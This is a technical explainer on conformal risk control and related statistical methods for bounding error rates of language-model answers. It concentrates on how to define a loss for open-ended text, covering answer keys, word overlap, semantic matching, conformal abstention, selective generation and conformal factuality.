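# Controlling risk on open-ended LLM answers: how to define loss for free-form text

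## How risk control works and what it requires of a loss

Risk control is a family of statistical methods that keep a system's average error below a limit its operator sets in advance. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. Conformal prediction turns a model's single guess into a set of candidate answers that contains the right one with, say, 90% probability. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to any bounded numerical measure of how bad an output is. The method needs no knowledge of a model's inner workings, so it suits language models. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) lists safety violations, factual errors, delay and dollar cost among the things one might control this way.

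A company might use a small language model to answer customers' questions. The software gives each draft answer an uncertainty score between 0 and 1, perhaps based on the probabilities the model gave to its own words. If the score is below a threshold u, the customer gets the draft. Otherwise the system abstains or passes the question to a stronger, more expensive model. Risk control is a way of choosing u. Raising u lets the small model answer more questions but also lets more mistakes through, and at u = 0 the small model never answers.

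The loss is a number that measures how bad one answer is, with 0 for no fault. For a sum or a multiple-choice question it is simply 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk is the expected loss over the queries the system will meet, and the tolerance, ε, is the highest risk the operator accepts. Nobody can observe the risk directly, since it concerns queries that have yet to arrive. What the operator does have is a calibration set: some hundreds or thousands of queries with known losses, used to choose u before deployment. A calibration set can mislead through bad luck, and the failure probability, α, is the chance that the risk exceeds ε after all. (Notation varies. Much of the literature writes α for the tolerance and δ for the failure probability.)

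A query on which the system abstains normally counts as loss 0, and the average runs over all queries, answered or not. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, give the case of a model that answers 10 queries out of 100 and gets 2 of them wrong. Its error rate among answers is 20%; its contribution to the risk is 2%. A customer who has just received an answer presumably cares about the 20%, and the simplest form of risk control bounds the 2%. (A query passed to a stronger model also counts as 0 if that model's answers serve as the yardstick, as in schemes that route between a thinking and a non-thinking model.)

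### A guarantee on average

Conformal risk control picks the threshold with one line of arithmetic. For each candidate u, add up the losses that the n calibration queries would have incurred at u, add one more loss at the worst possible value B, and divide by n + 1. Then take the largest u for which

(L₁(u) + … + Lₙ(u) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ ε.

For right-or-wrong losses B is 1, so the rule amounts to pretending that one extra query went wrong.

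To prove this, suppose the next query's loss is already known, and add that query to the other n to make a pool of n + 1. Let u* be the largest threshold at which the pool's average loss is at most ε. If the queries are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the next query is equally likely to be any member of the pool. Its expected loss at u* is therefore the pool's average, which is at most ε. In practice the next query's loss is unknown, so the rule uses B instead. Since no loss exceeds B, the resulting threshold is at most u*. If lowering the threshold never raises the loss, the expected loss at the resulting threshold is also at most ε.

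Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, but it still requires calibration queries that resemble future ones. For example, last year's questions about one product are a poor guide to next year's questions about another. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, took thresholds from one dataset and applied them to another where the model's error rate already exceeded the target. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers.

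The expected risk in this guarantee is an average over draws of the calibration set as well as the next query. In an experiment on marking tumours in medical images, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 images, measured the risk on 781 others, and repeated this over 1,000 random splits with a tolerance of 0.1. The risk averaged 0.0987, just under the limit, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. Many single splits must therefore have exceeded the limit, although some of the scatter comes from measuring on only 781 images. An operator calibrates only once, so their risk may be above the limit too.

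If the losses are independent draws and vary smoothly enough with the threshold, the expected loss also stays above ε − 2B/(n + 1), so on average the method leaves little of the tolerance unused. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (Bai and Ramdas, 2026) presents a way to use more of it. In an image-labelling test with 50 calibration points and a target of 15%, this raised the average risk from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number of candidate labels per set from 10.77 to 8.92.

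### A guarantee for one calibration set

Other methods give a guarantee about the calibration set the operator actually drew: with probability at least 1 − α over that draw, the risk at the chosen threshold is at most ε. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) does this with an upper confidence bound, which is computed from the calibration losses and is at or above the true risk with probability at least 1 − α. The simplest such bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For losses between 0 and 1, it is the observed mean plus √(ln(1/α) / 2n). A threshold passes if its bound is at most ε.

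An operator tries many thresholds, though, and each trial is another chance to accept one whose risk is too high. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. For each threshold, the null hypothesis is that its risk exceeds ε, and the calibration data yield a p-value against it. Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the threshold. The Bonferroni correction is a crude way to account for repeated trials: it divides α by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, 300 calibration queries and α = 0.05, that widens Hoeffding's margin from 0.071 to 0.113.

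Fixed-sequence testing avoids the penalty. The operator orders the thresholds before looking at the calibration data, usually starting with the most cautious, then tests each in turn at the full level α, stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. *PAC Reasoning* (2025), whose title abbreviates "probably approximately correct", explains why this needs no correction. The first threshold in the order whose true risk exceeds ε is determined by the population and the order, not the calibration sample. The procedure can select a threshold with risk above ε only if that first one passes its test, which happens with probability at most α.

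Any testing order is valid if it is chosen without using the data, but a poor order stops the testing early and leaves the system more conservative than necessary. A threshold that comes after a failure is excluded even if its own bound would have passed. If the operator cannot predict which settings are safe, they can start testing from several points and divide α among them.

One system can use both kinds of guarantee. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses conformal risk control to set the single parameter of its check for hallucinated statements. Its check for omitted facts has two parameters, which it sets by fixed-sequence testing over a grid. A method's name does not always indicate which kind of guarantee it gives. Kotte uses the name conformal risk control for a method with a high-probability guarantee, which bounds the error rate among the answers the system gives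 rather than among all queries.

### Twelve errors in three hundred

Suppose the calibration set has 300 queries and the system answers 12 of them wrongly at some threshold. The mean loss is 12/300 = 0.04. The operator's tolerance is 0.05, and so is the failure probability for the methods that need one.

| Method | Figure to compare with ε | Most errors in 300 that pass at ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
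| Conformal risk control | 13/301 = 0.043 | 14 |
| Normal approximation, 95% | 0.059 | 9 |
| Exact binomial bound, 95% | 0.064 | 8 |
| Empirical Bernstein bound, 95% | 0.100 | 2 |
| Hoeffding's bound, 95% | 0.111 | none |

Only conformal risk control passes, mainly because its guarantee is weaker. If the true risk were exactly 0.05, a sample of 300 would still show 12 errors or fewer about 26% of the time. Twelve errors are therefore weak evidence that the risk is below 0.05, and a method that must be right in 95% of draws cannot accept them. Conformal risk control can, because it bounds the average risk across draws, where underestimates and overestimates of a threshold's risk offset one another. The figure 0.043 is thus a test statistic for a guarantee about the average over many calibrations, not an upper bound on the risk of this particular threshold.

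The 95% figures differ because the bounds use different amounts of information about the losses. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any losses between 0 and 1, so its margin at n = 300 is 0.071 whether the system made 12 errors or none, and that margin alone exceeds the tolerance. With the mean still at 0.04, the operator would need about 15,000 calibration queries to bring Hoeffding's bound down to 0.05. The empirical Bernstein bound takes the observed variance into account, but it adds a term that doesn't depend on the variance, 0.029 here, and shrinks only as n grows. The exact binomial bound uses the fact that each loss is 0 or 1. Bates and colleagues recommend it for all such losses. For graded losses they recommend a bound built on a betting argument, which also adapts to the variance but is less loose.

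The normal approximation gives a tighter bound than the exact method but slightly overstates its confidence. It would accept a sample with 9 errors, but when the true risk is 0.05, a sample has 9 or fewer errors about 6.5% of the time, more than the stated 5%. Bates and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations, where the approximation often fell short of its stated confidence for small risks unless the sample was large.

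The choice of bound affects what can be certified. Among the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target that Kotte examined, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 at strict targets, the Bernstein bound 72 and a betting bound 80. At looser targets, Hoeffding's bound could certify more than the Bernstein bound. As a rule of thumb from their simulations, Bates and colleagues suggest a calibration set of around 1,000 queries for a tolerance of 0.1, a few thousand for 0.01, and about 10,000 for 0.001.

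### What the mathematics requires of a loss

The designer must fix the loss, the models, the uncertainty score and the list of thresholds before calibration, because the proofs assume that the same process produces the calibration losses and the next loss. If the designer tries several ways of grading and keeps the one that makes the calibration answers look best, the calibration losses will be too low to represent the loss on the next query. Tuning on other data does no harm. Kotte, for instance, combined several uncertainty scores into one by regression on a separate slice of data, and the guarantee still held.

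The loss also has to be computable, but only on the calibration queries. If the rule either answers or abstains, one grade per query is enough, since the loss at any threshold is either that grade or 0. Grading can therefore be slow and expensive. *Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026), a framework for generative models, points out that human evaluators can supply the grades when a question is so open-ended that no reference answer exists. When a reference does exist, a language model can compare the answer with it, and the theorem applies in the same way.

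Finite-sample guarantees also need a bounded loss. Conformal risk control and Hoeffding's inequality both use the bound B explicitly. With an unbounded loss, one answer in a million might do enough damage to dominate the average, and a sample of 300 would almost surely miss it. Bates and colleagues show that for otherwise unrestricted nonnegative losses, no useful upper bound on the mean exists at any finite sample size. The normal approximation can still be used if the variance is finite, but its confidence level is correct only in the limit of large samples.

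The original form of conformal risk control further requires that some setting be safe, which abstaining on every query provides, and that the loss be monotone, meaning that a more cautious threshold never increases it on any query. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) make the same two assumptions in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, where they filter doubtful claims out of a model's response. A loss that counts false claims is automatically monotone, because deleting a claim can remove a falsehood but never adds one. A loss that equals the answer's grade when the system answers and 0 when it abstains is also automatically monotone.

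The original theorem does not cover the error rate among answered queries, the quantity a customer would most naturally ask about, because the corresponding loss can rise as the threshold is lowered. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, rewrites a limit of ε on that rate as a limit on an ordinary average loss, where a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer 0 and an abstention ε. If lowering the threshold makes the system abstain on a query it would have answered correctly, the loss on that query rises from 0 to ε.

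Without monotonicity, the original rule can fail badly. Suppose a hundred thresholds are all too risky, their losses are independent, and each has a 1% chance of looking safe on the calibration set. At least one will then pass in about 63% of calibration sets. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) shows that with m thresholds and n calibration queries, the risk can exceed the tolerance by an amount of order √(log m / n), and that no better rate is possible in general for this selection rule. For 100 thresholds, the paper's bound on the excess is 0.056 at n = 1,000, which is larger than a tolerance of 0.05, and 0.018 at n = 10,000.

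There are several ways to control risk when the loss is not monotone. One is to replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at any threshold at least as cautious. This restores monotonicity but makes the method much more conservative if the original loss fluctuates a lot. *Learn then Test* does not need monotonicity, because the argument for fixed-sequence testing holds without it. Angelopoulos relies on stability instead. If adding or removing one calibration query hardly changes the chosen threshold, the expected loss can exceed its target only slightly.

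*Conf-Gen* relaxes the condition itself. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues state their result as a lower limit on a quality score, which is equivalent to an upper limit on a loss. They require that the expected loss on the next query never increases with caution, given the thresholds that the rule would select with and without that query in the pool. The loss on an individual query may still increase. This helps in one of their applications, where an image generator produces a series of pictures from an increasingly altered prompt to avoid copying a memorised training image. The system returns the first picture whose score clears the threshold. A stricter threshold selects a later picture, which is usually less of a copy but may be more of one in a particular series. The original theorem forbids such a series, but the weaker condition allows it as long as the loss does not increase on average.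 The guarantee is still an average over calibration draws.

The guarantee holds for any loss that meets these conditions, whether or not that loss measures anything that matters. In the example above, the 12 errors could come from a physician's judgments, a keyword search or dice rolls, and conformal risk control would return 0.043 in each case. A loss that is 0 for every answer also meets the conditions and, given enough calibration queries, passes at any tolerance above 0. An answer key avoids this problem by tying the loss to something the user wants. For open-ended generation, *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies labelling correctness and scoring answers as the bottleneck.

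## Why right-or-wrong marking fails on open-ended answers

An answer key sorts every possible answer to a query into right or wrong. Call the set of right answers A(x), where x is the query. Binary correctness gives an answer y the loss

ℓ(x, y) = 0 if y is in A(x), and 1 otherwise.

Often A(x) contains a single reference answer, and grading means checking whether y matches it. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a task-specific check compares each attempt with a reference and returns 1 or 0. *Conditional Performance Guarantee for Large Reasoning Models* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the same 0–1 loss as its example for verifiable answers, although its reference is a stronger model's output.

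The definition has three premises. A(x) must exist, meaning that something settles which answers are right before anyone grades them. Someone must be able to list its members, or at least check whether a given answer is one of them. And its members must all be equally good, since they all get a loss of 0. (Likewise, everything outside the set must be equally bad.)

### Four prompts

Three of the prompts below come from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two language models and vote on which is better. The request for a story is made up.

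One user could walk 1,700 steps in 15 minutes and asked how long 40,000 steps would take. The answer is about 353 minutes. All three premises of right-or-wrong marking hold here: arithmetic determines the answer, a program can convert "5 hours 53 minutes" into minutes and allow for rounding, and no correct figure is better than another.

Another user asked who was president of the United States in 1975. All answers that identify Gerald Ford are equally good, but nobody can list them all, because they include "Ford", "Gerald R. Ford", "Nixon's successor" and any number of full sentences. A person can check each of these at a glance, but comparing strings isn't enough, so the grader has to understand the answer.

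A third user had written a Python script to download a PDF from Power BI, Microsoft's reporting service, but Acrobat could not open the file. The likely cause is that the script never logs in and saves a sign-in page under the PDF's name. A reply might explain this and stop there. It might supply code that works but stores the user's password in plain text, or it might log in safely and show how to inspect what the server sent back. All of these replies help, so a set of right answers arguably exists, but its members are not equally good. (Checking is also hard, because running the code requires the user's account.)

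Suppose someone asks for a short story about a lighthouse keeper. A reader can reject a blank page or a recipe, but there is no standard for deciding which of the remaining texts are right. Two careful readers can agree on everything that happens in a story and still disagree about whether it is good. This request therefore has no set of right answers A(x) to list or to check an answer against.

### Three different problems

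Open-ended queries can pose three problems: a query may have many valid answers, the answers may differ in quality, and there may be no agreed standard for judging them. These problems are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the others, and they have different remedies.

Having many valid answers is a problem only when the check is too crude to accept them all. For example, a Scheme program that decides whether a number is odd can be written in endlessly many ways, but a grader can easily check any of them by running it on some odd and even numbers.

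A forecast of next month's orange-juice price has one right answer, but a forecast that misses by a cent is better than one that misses by a dollar. A graded loss, such as the size of the miss capped at 1, captures this difference, and risk control works just as well with a graded loss as with a binary one. An operator who prefers binary losses can reasonably count every miss above five cents as an error, but the guarantee then covers only how often forecasts miss by more than five cents.

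A question can have only two possible answers and still have no standard for choosing between them, as when a novelist asks which of two endings to keep. Someone has to choose a standard, and the loss then measures departures from it. A better check or a finer scale can't replace that choice. Technical questions can also lack a standard. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, compared GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus as graders and found a small group of prompts on which they applied different criteria, both of which Arena considers valid. On a coding question, for example, Claude might choose the answer that taught the user most, and GPT-4-Turbo the most practical one.

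### Arena-Hard, a benchmark without an answer key

All three problems occur in Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, described in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024). Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations and non-English text. A clustering algorithm sorted the rest into 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities it showed: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. Li and colleagues dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5, which left more than 500 topics. They picked 250 at random and took two prompts from each.

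This procedure favours technical work. A selected prompt can lack at most one of the seven qualities, and a request for a story seldom requires technical accuracy and often leaves the desired output vague. In a sample of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts labelled by GPT-3.5-Turbo, only 18% had six or more of the qualities, and 26% called for creativity. Li and colleagues acknowledge a possible skew towards technical domains, and Arena calls the selected prompts "mostly well-defined, technical problem-solving queries". Arena-Hard is therefore closer to verifiable tasks than ordinary conversation is, and a loss that works poorly on it will probably do worse on everyday requests.

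Even so, the collection is varied. The published dataset, *arena hard auto v0.1*, includes requests for a sad, slow chord progression in C major, a folk tune in ABC notation, a mounting for a prism, a go-to-market strategy for a managed services business, and a proof that a certain number ring is a principal ideal domain. Each entry has an identifier, a category, a topic and the prompt, but no answer.

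Some of these prompts could have an answer key. One is a programming exercise about whether a single swap can put three cards in order, and a few test cases would settle whether a program solves it. But the chord progression and business strategy prompts have no definitive answer to mark against. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced the website, describes a definitive ground truth as "sometimes unattainable" for complex tasks.

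Experts could write an answer key for some questions, but doing so is expensive. Li and colleagues report that GPQA, a set of 500 difficult multiple-choice questions, cost over $120,000 to produce, or more than $240 each. Having GPT-4-Turbo score all 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts cost about $500. The users who wrote those prompts wanted help and had no reason to supply answers. Arena-Hard therefore uses a language model to compare each answer with a baseline model's answer.

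Arena-Hard has two versions. The original, from April 2024, has the 500 prompts described above. Version 2.0 has 750 prompts, which *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) lists as 500 new user queries on topics such as software engineering and mathematics, and 250 creative writing queries. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) gives the same split, but *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the 750 prompts as evenly divided between the two kinds.

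The version matters when reading results. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports the two parts of version 2.0 separately, and Athene-V2-Chat scores 24.2% on creative writing and 14.3% on the hard prompts. A loss that works on the original 500 prompts has been tested on little fiction, where the lack of an agreed standard is most severe.

### Counting shared words

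If a reference answer exists, a fast way to allow for different phrasings is to count the words it shares with the model's answer. Precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that match the reference, recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). Token F1, which came into use with the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, ignores word order, as does ROUGE-1, which comes from summarization research. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. BLEU, from machine translation, counts matching runs of one to four words and penalizes outputs shorter than the reference.

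For the question about 1975, with "Gerald Ford" as the reference, exact match and ROUGE-L give these results:

| Answer | Right? | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerald Ford | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gerald R. Ford | yes | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| The president of the United States in 1975 was Gerald Ford | yes | 0 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| Nixon's successor | yes | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
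| Richard Nixon, not Gerald Ford | no | 0 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Exact match rejects three of the four right answers. Marking answers right or wrong with F1 requires a cut-off, and several papers on uncertainty use 0.5 for ROUGE-L. At 0.5, the full sentence fails and the answer naming Nixon passes. No cut-off gets all five rows right, because the wrong answer scores higher than two of the right ones. Recall does not penalize long answers, but it gives full marks to any text that contains the reference's words in order, even if the text denies the reference answer.

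Wang, Fan and Wang (2025), in *SAFER*, build a cut-off into the loss itself. Their system samples several answers to a question and filters out the uncertain ones. An answer is admissible if its match score against one reference reaches a threshold set by the user, and the loss is 1 if the final set contains no admissible answer. Lowering that threshold reduces the measured loss without improving any answer, so a bound of 10% means little unless the operator also reports how the matching works. (Wang and colleagues call their task open-ended because it offers no options to choose from. Many such questions, including the trivia questions in their tests, still have a single right answer.)

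### When the grader and the uncertainty score share a bias

Grading errors also affect the choice of uncertainty score. Researchers often compare scores by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has lower uncertainty than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) examined how this comparison depends on the rule that labels answers as right or wrong. The study tested eight uncertainty methods with seven such rules, on four question-answering datasets and four models of about 7 billion parameters each. The rules included word overlap, embedding similarity, and language models that compared the answer with the reference.

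Changing the marking rule changed the ranking of the uncertainty methods. Santilli and colleagues compared the rules with human labels on 450 answers from one model, 150 from each of three datasets. Four people labelled each answer. The language-model graders agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall with every word of the reference required. Most of the word-overlap and embedding rules used in earlier work agreed poorly, and their agreement depended heavily on the cut-off. The best cut-off varied with the dataset and the length of the answers.

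One comparison used the length of an answer as its uncertainty score. Length did about as well as methods designed to measure uncertainty when word overlap or embeddings supplied the labels, but came last when language models supplied them. The probability a model assigns to a whole answer is a product of numbers below 1, one for each token, so it tends to fall as the answer gets longer. ROUGE-L F1 also falls with length, as the full sentence about Ford shows. A long answer is therefore more likely to look uncertain and to be labeled "wrong", even if it is right, which makes the uncertainty score look better at finding errors than it is.

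Random grading errors are less harmful. Let p be the share of answers labelled right that really are right, and q the share labelled wrong that really are wrong. If grading errors are independent of the uncertainty score once the true correctness is known, the formula that Santilli and colleagues derive simplifies to

measured AUROC − 0.5 = (p + q − 1) × (true AUROC − 0.5).

With p = q = 0.9, a true AUROC of 0.80 becomes 0.74, and 0.70 becomes 0.66. Every method's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so with enough data the methods still rank in the correct order as long as p + q exceeds 1. If the errors depend on length, and some uncertainty scores do too, the distortion differs between methods and more data will not remove it.

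An operator who uses ROUGE-L to pick an uncertainty score may therefore choose one that mostly measures answer length. The system would then withhold long answers rather than wrong ones. Calibration would not reveal the problem if the operator also used ROUGE-L to grade the calibration answers.

Santilli and colleagues got these results on short factual questions, which they chose because correctness is easier to define there. They told annotators to ignore their own knowledge and judge whether an answer meant the same as the reference, which the language-model graders also saw. The experiment is therefore good evidence against word overlap, but weaker evidence that language models can grade Arena-Hard, which has no reference answers to compare with. Santilli and colleagues recommend checking language-model graders against human labels before using them on a new task.

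### Rewriting open tasks as checkable ones

A benchmark designer could keep right-or-wrong marking by having the model pick one of four explanations of the Power BI fault, instead of asking it for debugging advice. This would test whether the model recognises a good explanation, but not whether it can produce one or whether a user could follow what it produced.

Multiple choice also rewards guessing. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* uses five attempts per question to decide whether a model can solve it. One correct attempt is enough for mathematics problems without listed options, but multiple-choice science questions require three because a guess is more likely to be right. With ten options, a model guessing at random would get at least one of five attempts right 41% of the time, and at least three right less than 1% of the time.

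A short-answer version could require only the name of the fault. This is easier to grade than a full reply and harder to guess than a multiple-choice option, but it no longer tests the repair, so it can't distinguish code that protects the password from code that exposes it. Another approach keeps the free text and checks only its form. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* describes IFBench, a benchmark of 294 prompts that adds 58 kinds of verifiable instruction. For example, a program can check whether a story has exactly four paragraphs, but a dull four-paragraph story would still pass.

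Checklists preserve more of the original task. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) applies them to image generation, using 310 demanding prompts that users had submitted to a public text-to-image leaderboard. To test faithfulness, meaning whether the picture contains what the user requested, it breaks each prompt into questions such as whether the image is a 3D render. Some questions depend on the answers to others. Many different pictures can pass, so the method works well for prompts with multiple valid answers. The share of failed items lies between 0 and 1, so it can serve as a graded loss.

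For written advice, a checklist might include identifying the missing login, proposing a way to authenticate, and keeping the password out of the code. Someone has to write the items for each prompt and decide how much each one counts. Leaking a password is presumably worse than omitting an explanation, but a simple tally counts them equally. A good solution may fail the checklist because its writer did not foresee it, and an answer may satisfy every item yet be too confusing to use. For a story, the items can cover the requested characters and setting, but people may still disagree about what makes the story good. Checklists therefore work best where people already agree on what an answer needs.

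Some qualities, such as diversity, also belong to a collection of answers rather than to any single answer. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* uses NoveltyBench, a set of 1,100 prompts that call for diverse responses. A checklist applied to each answer separately would not penalize a model for giving every user the same acceptable story.

Rewriting open-ended questions as multiple-choice ones can also make the calibration guarantee less relevant to actual use. A threshold calibrated on multiple-choice questions comes with a guarantee about how the model chooses options, but that guarantee doesn't cover the advice users receive.

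## Judging whether two answers mean the same

The smallest change to right-or-wrong marking keeps the loss at 0 or 1 but compares meanings instead of words. A match function does the comparing. It takes a query x, an answer y and a reference answer r, and returns m(x; y, r) = 1 if the two answers mean the same and 0 if they don't. The loss is then

ℓ(x, y) = 1 − m(x; y, r).

If the reference answer is "Gerald Ford", a good match function gives "Nixon's successor" a loss of 0, even though the two phrases share no words. The function also takes the query as input, because whether two answers mean the same depends on the question. "Ford" and "Gerald Ford" mean the same as answers to a question about presidents, but not to a question about who made the Model T.

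*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) also allows a broader definition, under which two answers match if they are equally correct. If the query asks for a European capital and the reference is "Paris", then "London" matches. This accommodates queries with many right answers, but it makes the match function harder to compute. Computing it requires knowing that London is a capital, which the reference hardly helps to establish, whereas the narrow definition requires only understanding the two texts.

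### Building a match function

A match function can compute a similarity score for two answers and declare a match when the score reaches a cut-off, β. The score can count shared words, but recent systems more often use sentence similarity, which compares their embeddings.

Another way is to test for entailment. A text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis) if the hypothesis is true given the premise. "Gerald Ford, a former football player, was president in 1975" entails "Gerald Ford was president in 1975", but the reverse does not hold. Natural language inference classifiers label ordered pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, where neutral means that the premise doesn't settle whether the hypothesis is true. If the answer must entail the reference, it may add to the reference but may not leave anything out. If the reference must entail the answer, the answer may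 leave things out but may not add any. Requiring entailment in both directions rules out both additions and omissions, and comes closest to "means the same".

A language model can also judge whether two answers match. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues had Gemini Pro rate the similarity of two answers to a given question from 0 to 10, and counted 7 or more as a match. In one version of SAFER, Wang and colleagues gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the reference answer and the generated answer and told it to reply "Correct" or "Wrong". That prompt leaves the model to decide how much two matching answers can differ. It also omits the question, so "Ford" could mean a president or a car maker.

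The best choice depends on how long the answers are. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked several match functions by hand on 100 question-answer pairs from each of two datasets. On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with short answers, word recall with a cut-off of 0.5 made no mistakes, and neither did F1 with a cut-off of 0.25. The other dataset, Temporal Sequences, lists where a person was seen during a day and asks when they could have gone somewhere else. To a question with the reference "1pm to 4pm", Gemini Pro replied with a paragraph that gave the same answer and then went through every sighting to justify it. On this dataset recall made 13 mistakes and F1 made 45. Gemini Pro's own similarity ratings led to 4 mistakes there and 2 on TriviaQA. (Such mistakes also loosen the guarantee, by an amount that a hand-checked sample can limit.)

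### Conformal abstention

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues used this loss in a system that either answers a question or says that it doesn't know. Let a be 1 if the system abstains and 0 if it answers. The loss is

(1 − a)(1 − m(x; y, r)),

which is 1 only if the system answers and the answer fails to match. This loss is monotone, so conformal risk control applies directly.

The system also needs a score for deciding when to abstain. Gemini Pro answered each question once in its most probable words and ten more times with some randomness. It then judged whether each of the ten answers matched the first, and the score was the number that did. A version that used less compute put all ten into a single prompt and had the model estimate how many agreed.

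The score therefore uses a match function to compare samples with one another, and the loss uses one to compare an answer with the reference. The two functions can differ. A poor score makes the system abstain more often than it should, but the guarantee still holds. If the loss uses a poor match function, the guarantee applies to the answers that function marks wrong, which may not be the ones that are actually wrong.

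On Temporal Sequences, with a tolerance of 0.1 and 3,200 calibration questions, the system abstained on 11% of test questions and had an average loss of 0.065 when it used the match count as its score. When it used the answer's probability instead, it abstained on 22% and had an average loss of 0.084. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the two scores performed about equally well. No measure of agreement, including the match count, can detect an error that the model repeats every time.

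Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, uses agreement among samples in another way. It sorts the samples into clusters with the same meaning, often by two-way entailment. If cluster j contains a share pⱼ of the samples, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ.

If seven of ten sampled answers are Ford, two are Nixon and one is Carter, the entropy across these three clusters is 0.80. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed and 2.30 if no two did. When the model's word probabilities are available, the designer can add up the probabilities of the answers in each cluster instead of counting the answers.

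Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that entropy describes the model's whole distribution of answers, whereas the system must decide whether to return one specific answer. In the example, the entropy is 0.80 whether the system is about to return "Ford" or "Carter". The match count differs, because six other samples match a "Ford" answer and none match "Carter".

The share of samples in the largest cluster can also serve as a confidence score. If the model is well calibrated, answers with a 70% share should match the reference about 70% of the time. A semantic version of expected calibration error, or Sem-ECE, averages the gap between the share and the match rate. Risk control does not need this gap to be small. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) explains that risk control uses the score only to rank answers,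 and uses calibration data to determine which threshold is safe.

### Selective generation

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models*, control the error rate among the answers that the system gives. An answer counts as an error if it does not entail the reference, and the guarantee is that

P(y does not entail r | the system answers) ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − α over the calibration data.

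Lee and colleagues took questions from the Natural Questions dataset and labelled by hand whether each model answer entailed the reference answer. Hand labels are expensive, so one version of their method uses an entailment classifier to label 10,000 more pairs. This version uses the hand-labelled pairs to limit how often the classifier wrongly labels a pair as entailment, and includes that limit in the final bound. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to computer code. The paper's bound is the error rate under estimated labels plus an allowance for wrong answers that those labels count as correct.

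With a tolerance of 0.25 and a failure probability of 0.02, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 73% of the questions, and 15.9% of those answers failed to entail the reference. Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, answered 32% of the questions with an error rate of 6.9%. Both error rates are well below 25%, so the bounds were conservative. With a version trained on exact-match labels instead, GPT-3.5-Turbo answered only 53% to 55% of the questions, depending on the uncertainty score, and the target still could not be certified, because exact match had labelled too many good answers as wrong.

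### Conformal factuality

A long answer can contain ten true claims and one false one, and abstaining would throw away all eleven. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto instead split the answer into separate claims, score the system's confidence in each, and delete those that score too low. The loss is 1 if any remaining claim lacks support in the reference material, and 0 otherwise. A loss of 0 therefore requires the reference to entail the answer, which is the reverse of Lee and colleagues' condition.

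Suppose an answer about Ford contains four claims:

| Claim | True? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ford was president in 1975 | yes | 0.95 |
| Ford took office after Nixon resigned | yes | 0.90 |
| Ford had won the 1972 election | no | 0.70 |
| Ford had led the Republicans in the House | yes | 0.60 |

Removing the false claim requires deleting every claim that scores 0.70 or less, including the true claim about the House. The operator therefore records the highest score of any unsupported claim in each calibration answer. With 99 calibration answers and a tolerance of 0.1, the operator sorts these 99 scores, takes the 90th smallest, and keeps only claims that score above it. At most nine calibration answers then still contain an unsupported claim. Conformal risk control adds one imaginary answer that fails, so the failure rate is at most (9 + 1)/100, which equals the tolerance.

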